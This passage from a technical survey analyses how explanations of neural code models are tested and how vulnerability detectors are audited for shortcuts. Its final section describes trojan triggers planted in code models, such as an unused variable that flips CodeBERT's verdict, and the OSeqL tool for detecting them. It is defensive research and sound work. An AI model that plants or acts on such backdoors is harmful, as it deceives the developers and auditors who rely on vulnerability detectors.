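The added fragments also seem to resemble only the small programs that HuoYan uses to test sufficiency. HuoYan tests necessity by running the model on a nearly complete program with the wheat removed, and the described procedure doesn't appear to generate such programs. This gap is probably less serious, because nearly complete programs are closer to ordinary code than an isolated call is.

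The evidence against SIVAND is weaker than it appears from the table. SIVAND returns one of possibly many sufficient sets, and a single changed prediction early in the search can lead it to a different one. Both sets could be sufficient in both models, so a different result after retraining is a sign of instability, but not necessarily of a problem with unfamiliar inputs.

To separate the two, the researchers would need to retrain each model on the original data with a different random seed and run SIVAND again. The explanations would probably still vary somewhat. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) notes that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. If SIVAND's explanations also matched only 40% of the time with a new seed, the fragments would not have caused the mismatch. This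 control matters less for WheaCha because its agreement is so high.

### Criteria that rank explanations differently

Even if a model handles every fragment sensibly, two tests can disagree about which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with an example with four features. The predicted label has a probability of 1.00 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

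This example compares three explanations using sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity measures how well an explanation's scores predict the real changes in the model's output, calculated here as the average squared error when one feature at a time is missing. The other two criteria use only the two highest-scoring features. The table gives the results on a probability scale.

| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
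|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. A's scores are exactly the leave-one-out scores, so A is perfect on infidelity, but it comes last on the other two criteria. Because there are only four features, keeping features 1 and 2 leaves the same input as removing features 3 and 4. The model's probability for that input is 0.05, which gives A its bad sufficiency score and C its good comprehensiveness score.

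The example doesn't rely on an erratic model, since adding a feature never lowers the probability. However, none of the three pairs is close to sufficient, so any pair chosen by these criteria leaves out something important.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that it is not enough to require a faithful explanation without specifying what the explanation is meant to show. A list of tokens can mean either that the tokens are enough to produce the prediction or that the prediction depends on them. Their case study is about the reasons American banks must give for refusing credit, but the argument also applies to code. SIVAND tests only whether the tokens are enough. Wang and colleagues object that these tokens are rarely necessary, but this matters only if someone presents them as what the prediction depends on.

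The right test also depends on what the user wants to know. A programmer who wants to get rid of a warning needs tokens whose removal changes it. Someone looking for shortcuts may care more about whether a few tokens are enough to produce the label, because a detector that flags a function from one variable name is suspect even if the rest of the function would have led to the same label. Extracted features can also be compared with lines that programmers have identified as buggy, but the model may not have used the lines it should have.

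### How much text a test keeps

An explanation can also score well on a criterion for the wrong reason. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined "soft" sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two measures for models that generate text one token at a time. Both use attribution scores as probabilities instead of cutting the ranking at a fixed point. In the sufficiency test, the probability of keeping a word equals its attribution score, so a word with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the trials. In the comprehensiveness test, the same word is removed in 80% of the trials.

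The problem with soft sufficiency is that a method keeps more words if it gives high scores to everything. On film reviews, with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, and Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, kept 62. The other six methods kept between 8 and 21. Random scores got 0.132 on soft sufficiency, where higher is better, and Grad-ELLM got 0.138. None of the other methods exceeded 0.089. Random scores therefore beat Integrated Gradients on this measure, apparently because they left more of the review intact.

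Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power α, which they choose so that the average score equals a target π:

(s₁^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π.

Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 average 0.70. Raising them to the power α = 2 gives 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, and their order stays the same. The researchers repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

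After this correction, random scores ranked last on sufficiency for both models tested, on average over five datasets. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods for one model and two for the other. Grad-ELLM ranked first on comprehensiveness, but no method clearly won on sufficiency. The correction therefore helps detect random explanations, but not reliably.

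These results come from natural language tasks, and the studies of SIVAND, WheaCha and DeciX do not repeat them on code. The bias could be larger or smaller for programs, but its cause is purely arithmetical, so any comparison of code explanations needs the same precaution. A tool that highlights whole statements will keep more of a program than one that highlights single tokens, and may get a better sufficiency score for that reason alone.

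### Interventions from the model's own training

Another response to the out-of-distribution objection is to prepare the model for the test before explaining it. Madsen and colleagues give two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict the effect of intervening on the model, and the intervention must be one the model has trained on or been explicitly prepared for, which they call "validity". Replacing a token with zeros or a random word usually violates validity.

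Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets the condition for missing tokens because it is a diffusion language model, trained to restore masked tokens in a text. The masked share varies during training from none of the text to all of it, so the model learns to make predictions with any amount of text missing. To measure a token's influence, the researchers replace it with the same mask and record how much the output's score changes.

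Most code models don't meet this standard. CodeBERT was trained with only 15% of tokens masked, and developers usually fine-tune it on complete functions, so a test that keeps 5% of a function gives it an input very unlike its training data. Renaming a variable is less of a problem because the result is still an ordinary program, although the new name may be rare in that position.

Developers could mask random parts of each function while fine-tuning a vulnerability detector. Unlike ROAR, this would not require a second model for the test, because developers would explain the same model they use. Researchers have already fine-tuned language models this way to find rationales. The explanations would still be worth checking with full programs, since a model can learn to handle gaps well and use different features when there are none. Random masking also rarely removes every occurrence of one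 name and nothing else, which a test of that name requires.

Guide Labs proposes a standard that it built its own product to meet. Its report is mainly about general language models, although their training data includes code. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of the scores of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison covers the model's whole design, so it doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, a code model would lose from masking alone.

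## Comparing the features with what human programmers look at

The tests so far compare an explanation with the model. Other studies record which parts of a program or task description programmers pay attention to, and compare the explanation with those parts.

### Recording human attention

An eye tracker records where on the screen a person is looking. Software then picks out the fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot for at least 100 milliseconds or so, and matches each one to the text displayed there. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, express the result for a word r as its share of the total gaze time:

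share(r) = gaze time on r / gaze time on the whole function

Eye tracking lets people read normally, but it can't distinguish between short neighbouring tokens. *Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita et al., 2022) counts each fixation as a look at every character within four columns and one line of the measured point, so a person who looks at a one-letter variable also appears to look at the code around it.

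Paltenghi and Pradel's *Thinking Like a Developer?* (2021) uses a web page that blurs all the code. A token becomes readable only while the person moves the mouse or cursor over it, so the page can track exactly which tokens the person reveals. The method needs no special equipment, but Paltenghi and colleagues later objected that it forces people to read unnaturally.

A third option is to ask people which words matter. For *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, Kou and colleagues had two experienced programmers mark the words they considered essential in 1,138 descriptions of Python tasks, which took 192 hours of work. On average, a description had about 30 words, seven of which both programmers considered important. The words people believe they need may differ from the words they look at.

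### Naming methods and fixing bugs

In the 2021 study, 91 participants saw the bodies of Java methods from a set of 250 and had to find the methods' names. Two neural networks did the same task. Both have regular attention and copy attention, which picks words from the body to reuse in the name. In a talk on the study, Pradel (2023) gave the rank correlations between the models' attention and people's.

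| Model | Attention | All methods | Methods with F1 of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| CNN | copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer | regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

These models appear to look at code much as people do if we consider only their copy attention, but not if we consider only their regular attention. The high figures for copy attention make sense because a person naming a method also searches its body for words to reuse.

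Pradel concludes from the last column that more human-like predictions are more accurate. The difference in accuracy could also arise because some methods are easier to name. If a method's body contains the words of its name, people will look at those words, the model will copy them, and the prediction will be right.

*Thinking Like a Developer?* covers only naming. For program repair, *Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (2023) reports correlations with where developers looked of 0.35 for the model SequenceR and 0.44 for the model Recoder. The correlation between developers was 0.56, so Recoder was not far below human level. It was much worse than developers at the repair itself. According to Pradel's talk, developers produced plausible fixes in 68 of 98 attempts, whereas only 2 of Recoder's 80 highest-ranked suggestions were plausible.

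### Predicting where a developer looks next

*Follow-up Attention* tracked the eye movements of 25 developers at a large software company while they answered questions about programs in Python, C++ or C# in an ordinary code editor. One question was what could happen if a program that classifies triangles no longer called its `order()` function. Three language models answered the same questions.

| | Answers at least partly correct | Correlation with developers' gaze |
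|---|---|---|
| Developers | almost 70% | – |
| CodeGen (16 billion parameters) | 39.3% | 0.22 |
| InCoder (6 billion) | 37.7% | 0.20 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 36.3% | 0.04 |

GPT-J, which learned mostly from ordinary text, did almost as well as the others even though its attention had practically nothing in common with the developers' gaze. Within individual models, agreement was also not consistently linked to accuracy. InCoder agreed more with developers when both were right than when both were wrong, but the other two models showed no significant difference.

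Paltenghi and colleagues then used CodeGen's attention to predict the order in which developers move through code. Their method compares neighbouring layers of the network. If similar tokens attend to token i in one layer and token j in the other, the method treats j as a likely place for a developer to look after i. The resulting ranking of lines had a correlation of 0.49 with the developers' real movements.

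The abstract states that this method predicts the next line with 47% accuracy, compared with 42.3% for predictions from another developer's session. These figures actually measure the overlap between the top three predicted lines and the developer's top three. By rank correlation, another developer's session is still the better predictor (0.56 against 0.49).

The method worked best with the earliest layers. The researchers suggest that it may need little more than the token embeddings, the vectors the network starts with before processing any context. If so, the agreement may only show that related words have similar vectors, and it is little evidence of how CodeGen arrives at an answer.

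### The same model under different attribution methods

Kou and colleagues compared the marked words with those that six language models relied on, which they estimated using two methods that replace or delete words, four that use gradients and six that use attention weights. One of the replacement methods, BERT masking, uses a small language model to replace each word in turn with a plausible alternative, and the code model then writes its program again. A word scores higher the more the program changes when it is replaced.

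The table shows how well each model's top five words match the marked words, measured by F1, for some of these methods.

| Method | CodeParrot | CodeGen (2.7 billion) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 46.9% | 47.1% | 30.0% |
| SHAP | 30.2% | 30.0% | 31.7% |
| Input × gradient | 50.6% | 39.5% | – |
| Attention, last layer | 48.9% | 27.3% | – |
| Attention, first layer | 39.4% | 9.0% | – |
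| Tasks solved at first attempt | 3.6% | 23.7% | 67% |

CodeGen's agreement with people on the same tasks ranges from 9 to 47%, depending on the method. Kou and colleagues conclude that all six models consistently fail to match human attention, which is a fair summary. They also conclude that the models therefore do not reason like programmers, but that would require knowing which method describes the model correctly.

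They also rank GPT-4 as the model that agrees least with human programmers, and suggest that very large models may have developed their own way of reasoning. That ranking comes from BERT masking. With SHAP, GPT-4 has the highest agreement of the six models, by a small margin. BERT masking may also be less reliable for GPT-4, because if its programs vary from run to run, some of the change in output will not come from the replaced word.

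A useful ranking should have a larger share of important words in its top 5 than in its top 20. In this study, SHAP's share for CodeGen is 33% in both, which is what a random order would produce. The study used only 50 altered prompts per SHAP explanation, probably too few for stable scores.

In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, Li and colleagues also used SHAP and found no general relationship between the features the models relied on and the code programmers looked at. An eye tracker recorded 27 programmers as they read and summarized Java methods, and six models, including GPT-4, summarized 68 of the same methods. The correlation between a model and the programmers was significant for at most 22% of the methods, compared with 85% for a pair of models. Agreement with the programmers was also unrelated to the quality of the summaries.

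Significant correlations were often close to 0.5 or −0.5 and rarely in between. A gap in the middle is inevitable because the significance filter removes weak correlations. In a method with 20 tokens, for example, only values beyond about ±0.45 pass it. Li and colleagues, however, take the pattern as a sign that the relationship varies a great deal from method to method.

The two approaches even give conflicting results for particular kinds of token. Paltenghi and Pradel found that models mostly ignore strings, which people consider important, whereas the models in Li and colleagues' study relied more on literals (a category that includes strings) than people did. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the attribution method may not be the only reason for the conflict.

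### What agreement can show

If the features a tool extracts match the ones programmers look at, that is evidence that the explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. When a tool highlights an unsafe call, a security expert will agree that the call matters, whether or not the detector used it.

If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation should highlight different features from the ones programmers look at. *UntrustVul* (2025), which looks for untrustworthy warnings, gives an example where the detector IVDetect correctly flags a function but relies mostly on lines 1 and 5, which are unrelated to the vulnerability. An explanation tool that highlighted the vulnerable lines instead would match human judgement better but hide the problem. Comparing features with human judgement can therefore show that a model was right for the wrong reason, but only after faithfulness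 tests have shown that the model used those features.

Programmers also differ in what they look at, which limits how high any model's score can go. Su and McMillan compared each participant in three eye-tracking studies with the others in the same study. The average correlation was 0.53 for professionals describing single Java methods, 0.38 for programmers who could explore whole Java projects, and only 0.21 for programmers looking for memory bugs in C. A model with a correlation of 0.2 would therefore be typical of a participant in the C study but well below average in the study of single Java methods.

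### Training models on human attention

Su and McMillan used the data from these studies to train a model with about 350 million parameters. Training penalizes the model for predicting the wrong token, as usual, and also when the attention in its last layer differs from human gaze time. The model's correlation with people was 0.48, 0.45 and 0.25, in the same order as above, so in two of the studies it matched the group better than an average participant did. The researchers explain that the model estimates what people do on average, whereas each participant has individual habits.

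Two details make the task easier. The model receives the words that people looked at as part of its input, so it only has to predict how long they looked. The researchers also held out one participant at a time, but the other participants had read many of the same functions. The scores therefore mostly apply to new readers of code that the model saw in training. In a separate test that held out whole functions, the model had to predict the next five words a reader would look at. Training on gaze raised the share of correct words from 19% to 22%.

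Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EyeMulator*, use gaze to improve a model's performance at programming tasks. From recordings of 27 programmers, they estimate how likely people are to look at each kind of token. For loops, with 7,876 hits and 4,876 misses, the probability is 7,876 / 12,752 ≈ 0.62. Each token in the training data then gets the weight

w = base + 1 / log(frequency + 2) + probability of a look,

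and mistakes on tokens with a high weight cost the model more. A second part of the training rewards the model for preferring the tokens on artificial reading paths, which imitate the recorded ones.

They tested six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on completing code, translating Java to C# and summarizing Java, each with a small and a large training set. Performance improved in all 36 combinations of model, task and training set size. In translation, the share of exactly correct outputs rose by 3 to 6.6 percentage points.

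The 36 out of 36 result is less conclusive than it seems, because the researchers report a selected run for each combination, which favours positive results. The weights also depend on how rare a token is, and the baselines in the main comparison have no such weights, so part of the gain may come from token rarity rather than gaze. Training with the gaze probabilities shuffled among the token types would separate these two effects. In code completion, one model went from 74% to 99% exact matches with only 200 training examples. A programmer can usually continue a piece of code in several ways, so a result this close to perfect may mean that the model learned something specific to the dataset.

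*Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention* (2025) and *EyeLayer* (2026) also use human gaze data to train code models. If this kind of training becomes common, comparisons with people will be even harder to interpret. Su and McMillan's model, for example, has human-like attention because it was trained to, whether or not its predictions depend on the words it attends to.

### Whether extracted features help developers

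Programmers' opinions of an explanation are easier to collect than evidence that it helps them. Kou and colleagues showed 22 students eight tasks with code from CodeGen, along with the top ten words from each of three explanation methods. The students rated how well the words matched their own attention on a seven-point scale. SHAP scored 5.1, a gradient method 4.6 and an attention method 3.6. But the gradient method agreed better than SHAP with the words that the two programmers had marked (49% versus 41% for the top ten). Two measures of human agreement can therefore rank the methods differently. After seeing the explanations, 14 of the 22 students still did not trust the model.

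Khati and colleagues found in their survey that 54% of participants agreed with the model's rationales for completing code and 62% with those for writing tests. They see this as a misalignment between the model and human reasoning. The result may be useful for understanding the model, but it doesn't show whether the rationales helped participants tell good code from bad.

Another small study, in *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025), asked ten participants, mostly developers and testers, whether highlighted lines helped them recognise vulnerabilities. It compared correct highlights from the paper's own tool, WAVES, with incorrect ones from an older tool, LineVul. This comparison can show that correct highlights are better than incorrect ones, but developers using WAVES will see both kinds without knowing which are correct.

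*Vul-RAG* (2024) has a better design for this question, though it tests written explanations of vulnerabilities instead of extracted features. Six programmers judged ten pieces of C or C++ code, with either the detector's label alone or the label and an explanation. They were right in 60% of cases with the label alone and 77% with the explanation. If the 60 judgements were split evenly between the two conditions, the difference is five correct judgements (23 against 18), too few to be sure of an effect. Cito and colleagues' study of counterfactuals had no comparison group.

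The strongest evidence for extracted features is the WheaCha experiment with deliberately defective models. It measures whether people can find a bad model, which is a different skill from judging whether a particular warning is right.

Rabin and colleagues do not appear to have published the user study that they said SIVAND needed. The closest substitute is the WheaCha experiment, in which people did far worse with SIVAND than with WheaCha. Poor readability may be part of the reason, since SIVAND's own developers say it often corrupts programs "almost beyond recognition". A direct test would be to give programmers a mix of right and wrong predictions, show the reduced program to only half of the programmers, and count how many wrong predictions each group catches.

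## Auditing models for missed bugs, dataset shortcuts and planted triggers

Reduced programs are easier to judge for a vulnerability detector than for a method-naming model. The original function contains a known bug, so an auditor can check whether the reduced version still has it, without asking programmers which tokens look convincing. In 2020, researchers at IBM published an audit based on this check.

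### Whether the bug survives the reduction

The method, prediction-preserving input minimization (P2IM), adds one step to the kind of reduction that SIVAND performs.

1. Take a vulnerable function that the detector correctly flags.
2. Use delta debugging to delete tokens for as long as the code compiles and the detector still flags it.
3. Check the 1-minimal result for the original bug.

Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, the IBM group's follow-up, give this example of a vulnerable C function:

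```
void foo(int a) { int b = 10; int buf[10]; a += 3; buf[b] = 1; }
```

The array `buf` has positions 0 to 9, so writing to position 10 overflows it. Suppose the reduction ends like this:

```
void foo(int a) { int b = 10; int buf[10]; buf[b]; }
```

The bug remains because the function still accesses position 10. If the reduction ended with `void foo(int a) { int buf[10]; }` instead, the detector would be flagging a harmless function.

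A function that compiles either has the bug or doesn't, so a detector that flags the bug-free version is wrong, even if no programmer would write that version. A half-deleted Java method, by contrast, has no correct name to compare a model's prediction with.

Signal-aware recall (SAR) summarizes the audit in one number. Let TP be the number of vulnerable functions that the detector flags, FN the number it misses, and TP′ the number of flagged functions whose reduced version still contains the original bug. Then

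recall = TP / (TP + FN)

SAR = TP′ / (TP + FN)

Suppose a test set has ten vulnerable functions. The detector flags eight, and five of those keep their bug through the reduction. Recall is 80%, SAR is 50%, and the ratio of the two, 63%, is the share of correct warnings that pass the check. SAR can't exceed recall. It can also be used to identify a detector that flags everything. Recall would be 100%, but SAR would be close to zero because the search would strip every function to almost nothing.

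The first audit covered three types of network. These are the results for the graph neural network (GNN).

| Dataset | Contents | Recall | SAR | Correct warnings that lost the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | generated C functions with buffer overflows | 99.7% | 62.7% | 37% |
| Juliet | artificial test cases for static analyzers | 99.9% | 76.8% | 23% |
| D2A | functions from GitHub projects such as OpenSSL and FFmpeg | 69.8% | 60.8% | 13% |

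The GNN has almost perfect recall on the two artificial datasets, but for more than a third of the s-bAbI functions it flagged, it also flagged a shorter version without the bug.

### Why the gap is smaller on real code

The network missed 30% of the vulnerable functions in D2A, and its SAR there is the lowest of the three. The smaller gap on D2A therefore doesn't mean that the network recognises real bugs better.

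D2A pairs functions from before a bug fix with their fixed versions, which may explain part of the difference. The two versions share most of their code, so few surface patterns can separate them. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues, 2023) counted statements that can cause a vulnerability, such as array accesses and pointer operations. In D2A, vulnerable and other functions both averaged about 111 such statements. In Big-Vul, another collection of real C and C++ code, vulnerable functions averaged 146 and the others 50, so a detector could do well by counting risky operations or just flagging long functions.

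The check may also be easier to pass on real code. The median D2A function has 36 lines, compared with nine in the artificial datasets, and what remains of a long function may include the buggy line by chance. The first audit used Infer, a static analyzer, to look for the bug. When Infer's result didn't match the recorded bug, the audit compared lines instead and accepted partial matches.

The audit also works only on certain datasets, because the third step of P2IM has no clear answer when a bug depends on code outside the function. Risse and colleagues found that for most functions in the popular datasets, nobody can tell from the function alone whether it is vulnerable. They also cite a study in which the code that triggers a vulnerability was in a different function from its fix in about a quarter of cases.

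### Whether SAR is an upper bound

Suneja and colleagues treat SAR as a bound whose tightness depends on how they check for the bug. *Incorporating Signal Awareness in Source Code Modeling*, a journal article that covers both IBM studies, presents SAR as a measure of how much of a model's performance comes from learning what is relevant to the task. Whether SAR is an upper bound depends on which of two claims it is used to support.

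The first claim is that the detector warns only if the bug is present. Each bug-free program that it still flags is a counterexample. More searches could reveal counterexamples for additional functions but couldn't remove any, so SAR is an upper bound on this kind of reliability, provided the bug checker is right.

The second claim is that the detector responds to the bug at all, and SAR can underestimate how often it does. Suppose either the overflow or the harmless line `a += 3` is enough on its own for the detector to flag `foo`. Delta debugging keeps only one of the two. If it deletes the overflow, SAR counts the function as a failure even though the detector had learned to recognise the bug. To find such cases, an auditor could also run the detector on a small program that contains the bug and little else.

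SAR can also be too high. If a detector flags every write to an array, safe or not, the unsafe write may remain in the reduced input, and the detector then gets full credit for finding the bug.

Errors in the bug check can have a larger effect than any of this. Suneja and colleagues give the example of `CWE121_memcpy_81_bad`, a function from Juliet. Its line `memcpy(data, source, 10 * sizeof(int));` copies ten integers into a buffer that may be too small. The reduction deletes the word `memcpy` and leaves `(data, source, 10 * sizeof(int));`, which C accepts as a list of values. The bug is gone because the line no longer copies anything. A check that compares lines still finds most of the buggy line and counts the bug as present.

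For the follow-up, the researchers therefore relied on Infer alone and used only functions for which its verdict matched the recorded bug. A GNN on Juliet had an SAR of 12.8% with this strict check and 48.4% with the lenient one. The first audit had reported 76.8% for a GNN on the same test suite. Recall was 99.9% in all three cases, so the difference between 48.4% and 76.8% presumably comes from the choice of functions or from retraining the network. A single SAR value depends as much on these choices as on the type of network.

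The GNN may also have learned a shortcut. The function's name in this example ends in `bad`, which reveals the label. Suneja and colleagues replaced function names with a generic token for two of their three networks, but not for the GNN. If its training data contained the original names, the GNN could have reached 99.9% by relying on them. The search can't delete the name because a C function must have one. If the GNN relied on the name, the search could therefore delete nearly everything else without changing the prediction, which would fit a SAR of 12.8%. Renaming every function and repeating the audit would show whether this is the explanation.

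### Training on simplified programs

In the follow-up, Suneja and colleagues mainly wanted to improve SAR through training. They applied delta debugging to the training programs, this time without the model. Each shortened program had to compile, and Infer checked that it contained either the original bug or no bug. They labelled these programs accordingly and added them to the training data. For Juliet, this produced 9.6 times as many programs as there were in the original set. The table shows how adding them affected the GNN, with the amount added given as a percentage of the original set.

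| Simplified programs added | Recall | SAR, strict check | SAR, lenient check |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.9% | 12.8% | 48.4% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 15.4% | 51.1% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| 100% | 99.7% | 43.3% | 65.3% |
| all | 99.8% | 61.8% | 74.8% |

On s-bAbI, adding simplified programs equal to half of the original set brought SAR to 96% of recall. Adding ordinary programs to Juliet left SAR unchanged, so the improvement didn't come from the number of programs. On D2A, the ratio of SAR to recall rose by only 13.3%, despite 53 times as many programs to draw on. Recall itself rose by 22.1%, which Suneja and colleagues see as a sign that the original dataset was too small. A gain in recall is useful only if the detector doesn't also flag more harmless functions.

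Another method, which needs fewer resources, is to show the model simple programs first and complex ones later. This raised the ratio by up to 32% for the GNN on s-bAbI but didn't help the other two networks. It made no difference on Juliet and added 3.5% on D2A.

By its own measure, training nearly closed the gap on the simplest dataset but left much of it on the others. But the training closely resembles the test, because both use delta debugging to produce the fragments and Infer to decide whether a fragment has a bug. A network can raise its SAR by learning that small fragments are often harmless, without changing how it judges complete functions. WheaCha's retraining check has the same weakness. Risse and colleagues mention similar results for detectors trained to ignore certain harmless code edits, which overfitted to those particular edits.

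A better test would be to repair the bug in each of a set of complete functions and compare how often the detector stops flagging them before and after the new training. The improvement also seems to have been uneven. In the follow-up, 77% of the s-bAbI functions that passed the check at every level of training had no loop, while 88% of those that always failed had one.

### Removing the bug from complete functions

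Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, ran a similar test on five detectors. They collected code features that contribute to vulnerabilities and others that merely correlate with them, then edited functions to either preserve or eliminate a feature. If the feature makes the code vulnerable, a good detector should keep its warning when the feature is preserved and withdraw it when the feature is eliminated.

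The detectors changed their prediction after only about 2% of the edits that preserved the vulnerability, but they also kept their warning after about 84% of the edits that eliminated it, so the low first figure isn't good evidence of robustness. A detector that never changed its prediction would score 0% and 100%, and an ideal one would score 0% and 0%. The detectors were much closer to the first, so most of their warnings didn't depend on the feature that Das and colleagues had removed.

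The result complements SAR because it tests whether the bug is necessary for the warning in a nearly complete function. It doesn't show what else the detectors used. They may have relied partly on features that only correlate with vulnerability, since edits connected with these features lowered the recall of graph-based detectors by up to 29%. Risse and colleagues also mention a similar earlier result, in which leading detectors were barely better than chance at distinguishing a buggy function from its repaired version.

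### Whether high scores fall on risky statements

An auditor can also compare attribution scores with the code that causes a bug. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) did this for VulDeePecker, an early neural detector. It scored each token's relevance and collected the ten highest-scoring tokens from each code sample. It concluded from the tokens that recurred most often that the detector relied on artefacts of its dataset. One possible artefact is buffer size, which differs between the vulnerable and harmless samples.

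Steenhoek and colleagues extended the comparison to four pre-trained models, including CodeBERT, and four datasets. They used two answer keys. One contained the risky statements described above. The other, available only for D2A, contained the sequence of statements that Infer reported as leading to the bug. If B is the set of tokens in the answer key and M is an equally large set of tokens with the highest scores, the agreement is

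|M ∩ B| / |M ∪ B|.

The study averaged the results of four attribution methods. The median agreement was between 10 and 20% for risky statements and 5% or less for buggy paths. The study concludes that the models focus somewhat on risky statements and not at all on buggy paths.

Even the first half of this conclusion is doubtful because the reported agreement might be no better than chance. If the answer key contains a fraction f of all tokens, a random selection of the same size gives an agreement of about f / (2 − f), which is 11% when f is a fifth and 20% when f is a third. Risky statements include every addition, array access and pointer operation, so they could easily contain that share of a C function's tokens.

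They also report that models aligned better on the datasets where they performed better, as measured by F1. But F1 depends on the share of functions that are vulnerable, p. A detector that flags every function has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p).

| Dataset | Vulnerable functions | F1 of the four models | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2A | 53.4% | 57–68 | 70 |
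| Devign | 45.6% | 54–59 | 63 |
| ReVeal | 9.9% | 41–43 | 18 |
| Big-Vul | 5.8% | 39–41 | 11 |

If the test sets have the same shares, the models did worse than flagging everything on the two datasets that Steenhoek and colleagues describe as the better ones. These datasets also have more risky statements per function, so more agreement is expected by chance. The link between performance and alignment could therefore be due entirely to differences between the datasets.

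The researchers then tried to direct the models' attention to the risky statements by copying them to the start of the input. F1 rose in 11 of 16 cases. The largest gain was 9.57 points, for UniXcoder on D2A, but its new score of 66.76 (up from 57.19) is still below the score for flagging everything. The gains on ReVeal are more convincing because all four models improved, though only by 1 to 3.3 points. On Big-Vul, only one of the four improved.

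Agreement with the risky statements also rose, by 36 to 111% for the attribution methods. But the researchers counted the copied tokens as part of the answer key. If this increased the key from 20% to 40% of the input, the agreement expected by chance would rise from 11 to 25%, a larger relative increase than any reported for these methods. Agreement with the buggy paths fell. The experiment gives some evidence that the extra text helps, but little that it taught the models to look for bugs.

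### Scores from words and spaces

Risse and colleagues' classifier uses only word counts, and its performance varies by dataset. On Big-Vul, its F1 was 0.86 and the best neural model's was 0.96, so most of that model's score could be reached without understanding any code. On Devign, the scores were 0.62 and 0.68. Since flagging everything would give about 0.63, neither score is much evidence of shortcuts or of skill. On DiverseVul, the word-count classifier reached only 0.11 and the best model reached 0.48. That model must have used something that word counts don't capture, although it could be another shortcut.

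Whitespace may be another shortcut in Big-Vul. Steenhoek and colleagues cite an F1 of 91 on this dataset for LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT, but when they trained LineVul themselves on the same data split, it reached 39. They had replaced all whitespace in the programs with single spaces so that every model would receive the same input. If this caused the drop, more than half of the original score depended on indentation and line breaks. Steenhoek and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and other details of the training may also have differed. Training LineVul both with and without the original whitespace would show whether the change caused the drop.

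These audits mostly cover specialised networks with at most a few hundred million parameters. Steenhoek and colleagues left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because their analysis is white-box, meaning it requires access to a model's internals. P2IM and the edits used by Das and colleagues require only the model's answer. Risse and colleagues cite a study of large language models by Ullah and colleagues, in which the models' answers varied from run to run and their stated reasons were often wrong or unfaithful. Those results predate the current generation of models, so the audits would need to be repeated to show what large models can do now.

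### Finding planted triggers

A model can also depend on a trigger, which is an input pattern that an attacker has planted. A compromised model gives the answer the attacker wants when the trigger is present and behaves normally on other inputs. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) presents OSeqL, a tool that looks for triggers by applying leave-one-out deletion to lines.

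1. Delete one line, run the model on the rest, and record the label and score. Repeat this for every line.
2. Look for scores outside the normal range. One of the tool's three methods takes the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃ of all the scores and sets the range from Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁).
3. Discard any deletion that left the label unchanged, and report the line whose deletion changed the score most.

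In one example, a C function doesn't check whether a memory allocation succeeded. A compromised version of CodeBERT labels it safe because the function contains the line `int capacity = 5333;`, which declares an unused variable. Deleting this line is the only change that produces a score outside the normal range of 0.000075 to 0.001475, and the model then correctly labels the function vulnerable.

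Hussain and colleagues tested the tool on five compromised models and two tasks, defect detection in C and clone detection in Java (deciding whether two methods do the same thing). The table shows the results when the three techniques for finding unusual scores are combined by vote. The last column excludes warnings about lines containing only a curly brace.

| Task | Model | Triggers detected | Correct line | False alarms | Without braces |
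|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | CodeBERT | 100% | 100% | 66% | 34% |
| Defects | CodeT5 | 99.5% | 96.1% | 75% | 31% |
| Defects | PLBART | 100% | 100% | 56% | 52% |
| Defects | RoBERTa | 100% | 99.5% | 73% | 56% |
| Defects | BART | 99.5% | 94.9% | 84% | 41% |
| Clones | CodeBERT | 100% | 100% | 77% | 77% |
| Clones | CodeT5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Clones | PLBART | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
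| Clones | BART | 100% | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

RoBERTa is missing from the second task because it hardly responded to the trigger there. The false-alarm rate averaged 55% for defects and 75% for clones across all versions of the tool, with and without the brace filter.

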